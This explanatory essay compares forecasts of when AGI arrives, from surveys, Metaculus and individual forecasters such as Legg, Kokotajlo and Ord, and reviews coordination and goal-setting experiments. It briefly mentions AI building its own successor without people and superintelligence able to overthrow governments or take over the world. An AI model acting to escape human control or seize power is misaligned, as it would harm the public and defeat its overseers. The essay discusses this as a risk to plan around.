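The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its members and the wider community about priorities for a report on the future of the field. Of the 475 respondents, 77% put designing AI systems "with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of "the direct pursuit of AGI", while 23% preferred the latter (AAAI, 2025). About 20% of respondents were students. For 67% the main affiliation was academia, and for 19% it was corporate research. According to The Decoder, 53% were from North America.

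The 77% who chose the first option don't necessarily oppose AGI. Somebody who wants AGI as soon as possible, provided the risks are acceptable, could also have chosen it. The question was about priorities, so the answers don't show when respondents expected AGI or whether they thought anyone should build it. In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That is closer to a forecast, but it has no date, and a respondent who expected a new method next year could have agreed.

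In an October 2026 poll, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought such AI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. In the same poll, 52.4% said that reaching AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. The first three groups total 66%, so at least 18% of respondents must have thought both that AGI already existed or was less than about five years away and that it needed a breakthrough.

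### The dates side by side

| Threshold | Population | When asked | Median or 50% year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI: every task (Grace and colleagues) | Published AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation: every occupation (Grace and colleagues) | Published AI researchers | October 2023 | 2116 |
| HLMI: every task (Portfolio) | Published AI researchers | December 2024 | 2042 |
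| Full automation: every occupation (Portfolio) | Published AI researchers | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Every cognitive task (AI Futures Project) | Respondents to its survey | For the 2025 survey | 2030 |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | About 1,800 site users | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| First general AI (Metaculus) | About 1,900 site users | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Top-tenth professional, non-physical work (Forecasting Research Institute) | Expert panel | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
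| Top-tenth professional, non-physical work (Forecasting Research Institute) | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Well-trained person, wide range of intellectual tasks (Playtech) | 103 researchers | October 2026 | 2029–2031 |
| None; a choice of priorities (AAAI) | 475 members of the AAAI community | 2024–2025 | No date |

(The Cybernews range is where the middle respondent falls, which is not quite the same as a year with a 50% probability.)

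The dates range from 2028 to 2116, and the threshold each question sets clearly accounts for much of that spread. In 2023, similar people gave dates 69 years apart depending on whether they were asked about tasks or occupations. In 2024, the gap was 56 years. Two Metaculus questions, one of which adds a robot and a longer Turing test, have forecasts four years apart.

But forecasters also disagree for reasons other than the threshold. Respondents to the AI Futures survey gave 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. FRI's experts gave 2050 for AI that beats nine in ten professionals at most non-physical tasks, which should be easier. Agreeing on one definition of AGI would remove much of the confusion between forecasts, but these two groups would still disagree by at least 20 years.

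### Who answers

The choice of respondents can also move the date. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's influential survey of 2012 and 2013 had 170 respondents. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of them, the largest group, had attended a conference on AGI, and that this group was the most willing to respond. Only 29 came from a list of the field's 100 most cited authors. People who choose to work on AGI are more likely than other AI researchers to think it achievable.

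AI Impacts reduces this problem by writing to everyone who published at certain conferences, whatever their speciality. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, which had 352 respondents, or 21% of the researchers contacted. In December 2024, the response rate was 10%, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Grace and colleagues checked for bias in 2023 and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This suggests little bias in the characteristics they could measure, but people who think about AGI a lot might still have been more likely to reply.

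A different bias probably pushes the date later. Portfolio reports that the survey likely under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Their views do seem to differ from those of academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories. Company researchers see unreleased systems, but many also own shares whose value depends on optimism about AI, so adding more of them might not make the survey more accurate.

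Changes over time are easier to interpret than the dates themselves, since a constant bias can't produce a trend. AI Impacts kept the same definition of HLMI, and the researchers it added in 2023 from four extra venues had opinions similar to the others'. The move from 2061 to 2042 is therefore good evidence that researchers have come to expect HLMI sooner. Metaculus has less control over who takes part. Its question on weakly general AI had 1,523 forecasters in February 2025 and about 1,800 in July 2026, and *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that a group forecast can change purely because different people are making it.

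### The record on recent progress

Grace and colleagues caution that AI researchers' expertise doesn't make them skilled forecasters. In 2023, respondents gave all but six of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, and one of the six was solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. Three years later, Alpöge and Claude produced their proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, though the proof had not yet been officially recognized.

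FRI's panel has had a similar difficulty with nearer questions. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. When FRI's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In less than three weeks, the best figure had risen by most of what the experts expected in eight months. Their median year for eight-hour tasks was 2030, although that length is less than two doublings from the Mythos figure.

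The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a further reason to give the panel's 2050 date less weight, but we can't infer from it how far off that date is, because the panel's definition covers every non-physical occupation and METR's measure covers software.

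Respondents to the AI Futures survey did better. Their combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue. Their median date for HLMI was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* tested whether more accurate forecasters expect HLMI sooner by comparing respondents who expected it by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well, and the second group's slight advantage could easily have been luck. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will be able to do everything else.

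## Probability forecasts and what a single year leaves out

A survey's median doesn't show what each respondent thinks, but some forecasters publish their own threshold, probability and sometimes a whole distribution. Several of these forecasts concern 2028 or the months just before it. Shane Legg's is for minimal AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, has forecast AI that matches top experts. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave odds for an AI that builds its own successor. In September he joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and others in a paper about automating long research projects.

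In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's new odds for AI that can automate all white-collar work. The same month, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*.

| Forecaster | When | Event | By | Probability |
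| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legg | Late 2026 | Minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks people can typically do | 2028 | 65% (50% a year earlier) |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | End of 2028 | 27% |
| Clark | May 2026 | An AI that builds its successor without people | End of 2028 | About 60% |
| Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and others | September 2026 | AI that carries out research projects lasting months | Mid-2028 | None given; it "could" happen |
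| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | Before 2028 | 35–65%, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence strong enough to overthrow governments | November 2027 | About 33%, at the current pace |

OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated AI researcher is not included among the forecasts because it is a target. Metaculus's median forecast of August 2028 is for a different event, an AI system passing its four tests for "weakly general" AI.

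Suppose in December 2028 an AI designs, trains and tests a better model with no human help, but still can't learn a new employer's habits over a month. Clark's event would have happened, but Legg's would not. The September paper's would also have happened if the work took the equivalent of months. Kokotajlo's would depend on whether "virtually all" cognitive tasks can exclude learning on the job. The headline "experts expect AGI by 2028" would be right about some people in the table and wrong about others, and no single test could determine whether it was correct.

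The last two forecasts are conditional. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance of white-collar automation before 2028 if nobody slows down, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past that date. Her overall probability is 70% of 50%, or 35%. Lifland and colleagues published their forecast partly to argue for such a slowdown, and if companies take their advice, the forecast will go untested.

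Christiano's number covers only one year, so it isn't his forecast for 2028. If the second year also had a one-in-three chance, the chance by November 2028 would be 1 − (2/3)², or 56%. But he didn't give a figure for the second year, and it could be higher or lower.

### Legg's forecast, worked through

Legg has named almost the same years since the 1990s. Legg (2009) wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he tried to put numbers on his beliefs, 2025 was his most likely year, but his average was 2028 because the probability he gave to the 2030s raised it. He was 90% sure that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

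On 31 December 2011 Legg left his prediction unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming that nothing like a nuclear war got in the way. Those two numbers determine the whole curve. The calculation that follows works out what his description implies, but Legg did not publish it himself.

In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. If μ is the centre of the bell curve and σ its spread, then:

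- the mean wait is e^(μ + σ²/2)
- the most likely wait is e^(μ − σ²)
- the median wait is e^μ

Measured from the end of 2011 to the end of each year Legg named, the mean wait is 17 years and the most likely wait is 14. Dividing the formula for the mean by the formula for the most likely value gives 17/14 = e^(1.5σ²), so σ is about 0.36. The median wait is then 15.9 years, which puts Legg's median at the end of 2027. His 80% interval runs from about the end of 2021 to early 2037.

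In 2011, this curve gave a 57% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. As with the Metaculus forecast, each year that passes without AGI removes that year's share of the probability and scales up the rest. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, 56.7% of the original probability remains, of which 13.8 points fall in 2027 and 2028. The chance of AGI by the end of 2028 is then 13.8 divided by 56.7, or 24%.

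| If AGI has not arrived by the end of | Chance that it arrives by the end of 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| 2011 | 57% |
| 2020 | 55% |
| 2023 | 45% |
| 2025 | 33% |
| 2026 | 24% |

Updating Legg's 2011 probability curve only for the fact that AGI hasn't arrived would now give about a one-in-four chance for 2028. Legg himself gave 50% in December 2025, when The Decoder reported his forecast, and later 65%. The year he forecasts has barely changed in 15 years, but he has needed increasingly favourable evidence to keep it.

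Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how strong the evidence must be to raise a 24% chance to 50% or 65%. A 24% chance is odds of about 1 to 3, and a 50% chance is even odds. To justify 50%, what Legg has seen since 2011 must be about three times as likely if AGI arrives by the end of 2028 as if it doesn't. To justify 65%, it must be about six times as likely. The progress of 2026 could plausibly be evidence of that strength. For example, GPT-6 Astra did well on unfamiliar games that every model had failed in March. Legg described that sort of milestone around 2011, when an interviewer asked him what would show that AGI was near. He suggested a machine that could learn a really wide range of games and transfer its understanding between them.

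The 24% depends heavily on the width of the curve, and Legg was not consistent about the width. In the same interview he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. A log-normal curve fitted to those three dates has nearly the same median as the curve behind the 24% but is almost twice as wide. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the wider curve gives about a 13% chance that it arrives in the next two years, because so much of the remaining probability lies after 2030. Raising that forecast to 65% would require evidence about 12 times as likely if AGI arrives in those two years as if it does not.

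Legg may also have changed what he is forecasting. His old posts refer to "roughly human level AGI", and he defined minimal AGI much later. If minimal AGI is easier to reach, the change in definition could explain part of the rise to 65% without any new evidence about progress.

His near-term record modestly supports his judgement. In 2011 he also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, language and control of movement, all mostly learned. DeepMind's Gato, a single model that could do many of these things, fits the description fairly well, but it appeared in 2022, more than two years after his deadline.

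### Kokotajlo's distribution

Kokotajlo is one of the best-known people who expect AGI soon, but the forecast he had published by March 2026 covered a very wide range of dates. For AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, his most likely year was 2028 and his median was 2030. He gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2028. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. For artificial superintelligence, the 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2195.

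Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, divided Kokotajlo's distribution for expert-level AI by American presidential term.

| Presidential term | Chance that expert-level AI arrives in it |
| --- | --- |
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later, or never | 24% |

The mode is in the current term, but the next term is the most likely of the four rows and contains the median. An official who planned only for the next term would ignore 65% of the distribution, including arrival in the current term, which would leave the least time to prepare.

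Kokotajlo and his colleagues revised their forecasts repeatedly during 2026, using narrower milestones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported slightly shorter timelines and a new method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had been extending the trend in METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. But nobody knows what length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. They now preferred to measure "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They subtracted 1 from this factor, estimated how quickly the result doubles,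 and extended that trend. For example, if AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast, one doubling would make them twice as fast and a second would make them three times as fast.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The largest revision came less than three months later. METR had examined internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This agrees with METR's central estimate, which HeadTopics reported as 1.9, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

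In August, Kokotajlo had forecast a less than 4% chance of so large a factor by November. He had also given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company would rather have such a system alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. In November, all the authors expected such a researcher in 2027, though they reached their dates in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
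| --- | --- |
| Extend recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rate at which each gain in capability adds more speed | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
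| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match a factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of these methods use the same few measurements of a single company. The last method is especially sensitive to METR's estimate, because it discards every run that doesn't match it. At the bottom of METR's range, a speed-up of 1.3 with 80% due to AI gives a factor of only 1.24. That would be close to the 1.2 that Lifland and colleagues used for May, and a much weaker reason to move a forecast by years. METR also could not publish some of the data behind its estimate. Lifland and colleagues warn that they wrote quickly and may have made mistakes, though they doubt any would overturn the conclusion.

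If METR's central estimate is right, it also suggests that the earlier forecasts were too confident. One outcome that was given a 4% chance proves little, but a forecaster who is surprised within three months should suspect that the distribution was too narrow. The same evidence can therefore justify both an earlier median and a wider range around it.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change and thought people should have made much of it months earlier. But he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. He considered a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails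 when the crucial events come later.

Naam makes a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Like Fletcher and Vu Khan, he argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, he finds that AI completes much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than either the AI 2027 scenario or METR's trend would predict.

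Naam's objection applies to the November forecasts, because METR's estimate of the speed-up is also based on tasks with clear scores. Both could be right if AI is improving twice as fast at work that a computer can mark but only slowly at deciding what to work on. But they studied different companies, and Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't released enough detail. Similar measurements of everyday research at Anthropic would do more to settle the disagreement than another extrapolation.

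### Ord's case for broad timelines

In his March 2026 essay "Broad Timelines", Ord argued that most people should stop trying to decide whether short or long timelines are correct, and should instead spread their probability over a broad range of dates and plan for the whole range. He was forecasting transformative AI, which he loosely defined as AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were misaligned with ours. His median was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from three to 100 years away.

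His first reason is that well-informed people disagree. Dario Amodei wrote early in 2025 that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" was possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The thresholds differ, but not by enough to explain such a gap. Holding a narrow range means thinking that the people who disagree with you are very unlikely to see things more clearly than you. But when people with similar knowledge disagree, each should expect to be the one who is wrong about half the time.

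Legg had met the same argument in 2009, when Carl Shulman commented on his post. Shulman asked whether people with comparable knowledge would make similarly clustered predictions. If not, he wrote, Legg needed a good explanation for the disagreement before he could be 90% sure of an 18-year window. Legg answered that very few people followed both neuroscience and AGI, and that those he had asked mostly agreed with him, though he admitted this was probably a biased sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a leading cognitive scientist who disagreed strongly.

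Ord's second reason is that the experts' own distributions are broad. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each drew one for the arrival date of AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but the curves had similar shapes and overlapped a great deal. Ord suggests that combining the three would be reasonable. The usual method is to average the probabilities for each date. If one expert gives 30% by 2029 and another gives 10%, the combined forecast is 20%. The combined forecast has a wider range than a typical individual forecast because it includes the disagreement between the experts.

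Ord also gives reasons why AGI may take longer than recent progress suggests. In a podcast interview recorded in July, he said that AI keeps beating benchmarks but nobody knows how many remain. He added that companies can't keep increasing their spending on computing power at the same rate, and that the largest recent gains are in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each attempt and reward the right answers. A computer can't check attempts at running a café in the same way, and an AI that learned by trial and error might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first. Even so, Ord couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

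The argument from disagreement is weaker when some forecasters have better records than others. In Todd's review, the forecasters who expected the slowest progress did worst, and even his figures for a "continuation of trend" to the end of 2026 were too low. These errors are a reason to give more weight to the early part of Ord's range, but not to remove the later part, which depends on what happens if progress stalls.

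### What a broad distribution means for planning

Ord thinks politicians are likely to make two mistakes with uncertainty. The first is to choose whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The second is to wait for experts to agree. They probably won't agree until the event is very near, when only crude responses are left. The mayor should prepare an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon and also start building earthworks that will take years.

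The best plan depends on when transformative AI arrives, because the world will change in the meantime. If it arrives in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main technology will probably be much the same as now. By 2035, an investment bubble may have burst and removed today's leading companies, China may have built its own advanced chip industry, and unemployment may have led voters to demand regulation. Ord therefore advises people who expect a long wait to rely less on plans tailored to present conditions and to be less willing to compromise their values for whoever currently holds power.

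He also defends projects that take years, such as founding an organisation, starting a research field or writing a book. He allows about five years for a book to have an effect and gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. The risk that the book comes too late therefore removes only a fifth of its expected value. That fraction depends on whose forecast you use.

| Chance that AI arrives before the project pays off | Share of its value left | How much better than a quick project it must be |
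| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% (Ord's figure for five years) | 80% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 20% | 5 times |

(The table assumes that the long project is worthless if AI arrives first and that the quick one always pays off.)

Ord says that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, so a long project can still be the best choice after a 50% discount. Under the November forecasts, the discount on a five-year project would probably be larger, so only exceptional projects would be worth starting. His method still works with those numbers, but his encouragement to write books depends on his later dates.

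He wants people to cover the range of possible dates between them, without each person hedging against every date. Someone who can do useful work now should continue, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it. He thinks governments do far too little to prepare for early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against it and begun to bet on it.

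### Should most effort go to the early years?

One reader who agreed with much of the essay replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. He argued mainly that work aimed at early arrival has more effect, because fewer people are doing it, less of the world will have changed by the time it matters, and early arrival is more dangerous. He also expected work designed for short timelines to be more useful if AI came later than work designed for long timelines would be if AI came early.

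Focusing on early arrival could be correct even if early arrival is unlikely. Suppose there is a 28% chance of AI arriving in the current presidential term, and that each hour of work aimed at that case does three times as much good, if the case occurs, as an hour aimed at a later arrival does if arrival is later. The expected values are 0.28 × 3 = 0.84 for work aimed at early arrival and 0.72 × 1 = 0.72 for work aimed at later arrival, so the first is higher. If work aimed at early arrival did only twice as much good, its expected value would be 0.56, which is lower than 0.72. With a 10% chance of early arrival, it would need to do more than nine times as much good to have the higher expected value.

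Nobody has measured that multiplier, and it won't stay constant, because the fiftieth team to write an emergency plan will achieve much less than the first. This favours dividing people between the early and later cases over putting everyone on the early one, though Ord accepts that short-timeline work has special advantages. The counterargument that the reader took most seriously was that much of the effort should go into making a good future better, rather than avoiding catastrophe, and that such work has more effect if there is a long time to do it. He didn't agree with either claim, but he was very uncertain.

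Another reader disagreed with Ord about how well people already hedge. He wrote that many researchers study social problems that AI might cause without asking how anyone would use their results if AI arrived in a few years. He wanted more work on delaying AI. A third reader worried that companies use short timelines as an excuse, arguing that AGI is coming soon, so they must reach the frontier first to make it safe. Arguing from a date to a policy carries this risk even with a broad distribution, because a company can cite the early end of the range.

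### How to tell people

Ord says that when Kokotajlo's median forecast for expert-level AI was four years away, almost anyone hearing "four years" would have understood something like three to five. But Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within about one year and another 10% that it would take more than about 25. If a named year passes without the predicted AI arriving, people may also dismiss everyone who mentioned that year, including those who only called it possible.

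But a distribution is hard to explain in conversation. One reader told Ord that most of his friends would need an hour and a large napkin to understand one, and that people had found "between 2030 and 2040" vague and unhelpful. Another suggested giving three dates, by which arrival is 25%, 50% and 75% likely, because American colleges publish admitted students' test scores in a similar way. The first reader thought three dates would confuse more than nine in ten people he knew.

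Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule it out before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. This is short enough for conversation and gives a listener both a reason to prepare now and a reason not to stake everything on the next few years. But the speaker still has to define "it". Readers objected that Ord's examples of transformative AI, such as the ability to take over the world and a doubling of technological progress, could happen years apart. He agreed but said he knew of no exact definition that would serve the same purpose. A measurable threshold, such as AI doing 99% of remote jobs, would make forecasters spend their time on the last 1%, which might stay with people for legal reasons, whereas he wanted to know how long there was to make AI safe.

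## Why one number helps people coordinate: theory and experiments

A single year leaves out most of what a forecaster believes, but a large group can act on it more easily than on a probability distribution. Suppose a government, a hospital network and several power companies want to rehearse their response to an AI-run cyberattack. The rehearsal only works if they all take part, so agreeing on a date matters more than each getting the date it thinks best. This is the strongest reason for naming one year, and it holds even if nobody knows when AGI will arrive.

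### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people can coordinate without talking to each other. He asked people where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if they hadn't arranged a place. Many of his students chose the clock at the information desk in Grand Central Station, and the American Economic Association adds that they would have gone at 12 noon. A library would have worked just as well, but they chose the station because each expected the other person to choose it, which makes it a focal point.

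Numbers can be focal points too. According to Econlib's *Thomas Schelling*, when two people will be rewarded if they name the same positive integer, both typically choose 1. A round or much-discussed year could stand out similarly. A year they have all heard of could help the companies and governments concerned with AI match their plans, even though no central authority can set a timetable for all of them.

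In Steelman's interview *Thomas Schelling* (2005), Schelling traces the idea to a drive across the United States with two college friends. After losing one another in San Antonio, they each spent an afternoon thinking, without discussing it, about where to meet if they got separated again. All three chose the main post office. Every city had exactly one, and they had already arranged to collect their mail there.

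Focal points depend on what people have in common. Schelling's students in the 1950s mostly attended men's colleges, and they often met dates from women's colleges in New York, where their trains arrived at Grand Central. When he asked later students where they would meet someone in New York, they almost never chose Grand Central. Similarly, a year that seems obvious to people who read AI forecasts might mean nothing to a hospital manager. Being well known also doesn't make a year a better forecast.

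A focal point works best when nobody gains by choosing differently from everyone else. Once the power companies have a date for the rehearsal, none of them benefits from turning up a month later. But if preparing is expensive, and each company benefits from what the others spend, a company might agree to the date and then not prepare.

### Known and uncertain thresholds

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how groups deal with this temptation in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Groups usually cooperated to avoid a shared loss when they knew how much they had to contribute. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much they had to contribute.

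Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the amount of uncertainty at which this happens. They used 500 German students in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of five versions of the game. Two versions reused the 2012 results. Each student had €11 and could buy poker chips for a common pool, up to ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05, whoever had bought it. If the pool fell short of a threshold, everyone lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but the pledges were not binding.

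In one version the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, a computer picked it at random from a range centred on 150, after the students had bought their chips.

| Threshold | Average chips per group | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | None | 55% |
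| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | None | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. No group in the third row had any chance, because none bought at least 140 chips.

A student's incentives explain the sudden drop. Suppose everyone else has done their share and she is deciding whether to buy another expensive chip. It costs €1 and pays her back €0.05, so she is €0.95 worse off. If the range is 10 chips wide, the chip lowers her chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to her. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip lowers her chance by only 5 points, which is worth €0.75, so she does better to keep her money. Buying the chip stops being worthwhile once the range is wider than about 15.8 chips (15 ÷ 0.95).

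Even on the wrong side of that line, the group as a whole still gains from cooperating. With a range of 140 to 160, ten students would each have finished with €12 if they had all bought 16 chips, and with minus €4 if nobody had bought any. A separate payment of €20 covered that loss. The students knew this and mostly proposed the right target, but too few were willing to pay for it.

The known threshold of 150 also had an obvious focal point, since each student could buy 15 chips. To be sure of reaching 155, some had to buy 16 and others 15, with no way of deciding who should buy more. This may partly explain why only half as many groups were certain to avoid the loss.

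A group can tolerate a wider range when its members have more to lose. If the loss had been €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would have been 158 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 would have been narrow enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Someone who believes that AGI would be catastrophic for an unprepared world could therefore argue that people have good reason to cooperate even if the date is very uncertain. This only follows if each person also believes that their own contribution noticeably changes the odds.

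Uncertainty may shrink as an event approaches. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether groups can recover when uncertainty shrinks. They put 240 people into groups of six and gave each person $40, from which they could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. Some groups knew they needed to contribute $120 between them. The rest knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, and some of these received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range.

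| Information about the threshold | Average total | Groups that reached $120 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $120 throughout | $119.00 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101.40 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109.40 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124.20 | 70% |

The narrowest range clearly raised contributions. It also seems to have helped more groups reach $120, but with only ten groups in each row, the difference between 30% and 70% could be luck. Only two of the ten groups in the last row contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

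In all these games, the players knew the range and that every amount within it was equally likely. Nobody knows the true probabilities for AGI. It isn't clear how much harder this makes coordination. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some studies find groups do worse when they don't know the probabilities, while others find no significant difference.

### Uncertainty about the deadline

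These experiments varied how much a group had to contribute, but a date for AGI is about how much time people have. *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) kept the amount fixed and varied the deadline. Each group of six had to collect 120 units, and each player could give up to four per round. If a group fell short, its members had a 90% chance of losing everything they had left.

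Twelve groups knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds. For 14 other groups it could end at any point from round 8 onwards, and for another 15 from round 6 onwards, with a virtual die roll deciding each time. All the players knew that the average length was ten rounds.

The players with an uncertain deadline contributed earlier, and the greater the uncertainty, the more they gave in the first five rounds. Giving early made sense because a group that gave 12 units per round would reach the target only in round 10, and under the greatest uncertainty the game had just a 41% chance of lasting that long. Groups with a known deadline gave less after round 5 and made up for it in the last round.

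More than 65% of the groups with a known deadline reached the target. Groups with a slightly uncertain deadline did about as well, but fewer groups succeeded when the deadline was very uncertain. Uncertainty also led more people to give either more or less than a fair share. With so few groups, we can't tell how much uncertainty a group can tolerate, but the results suggest that an exact date has a drawback, because people then know how long they can put things off.

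One remedy might be to set intermediate dates. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which groups also had to reach a smaller target by the middle of the game. The smaller target modestly raised their chance of reaching the final one.

The experimenters could make a threshold or deadline certain by announcing it, because they controlled the game and the players believed them. A government that announced "AGI in 2028" could not make that date certain. If its power companies privately expected 2045, the announcement would leave them uncertain and give them a reason to distrust the government. None of these experiments tested what happens when people hear an exact number and don't believe it.

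### Specific goals and their side effects

A date can also affect how hard people work. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed 35 years of research in *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002). People given specific, difficult goals performed better than people told to do their best, across more than 100 tasks and over 40,000 participants. In one of Latham's field studies, logging crews had been loading their trucks to about 60% of the legal weight limit. After he gave them a goal of 94%, they soon exceeded 90%.

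Locke and Latham think specific goals work by directing attention, increasing effort and persistence, and prompting people to look for better methods. For a goal to work, people have to be committed to it, have the necessary ability and receive feedback on their progress. A logging crew can weigh its truck after every load, but someone working towards AGI by 2028 has no agreed way to measure how much work is left.

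Loading a truck is also a task that people already know how to do. When people are still learning a complex task, a difficult performance goal can make them do worse than being told to "do your best", because worrying about the result distracts them from finding a good method. For such tasks, Locke and Latham recommend learning goals, such as finding a certain number of ways to solve the problem. Much of the work needed to make AGI safe probably consists of complex tasks that people are still learning.

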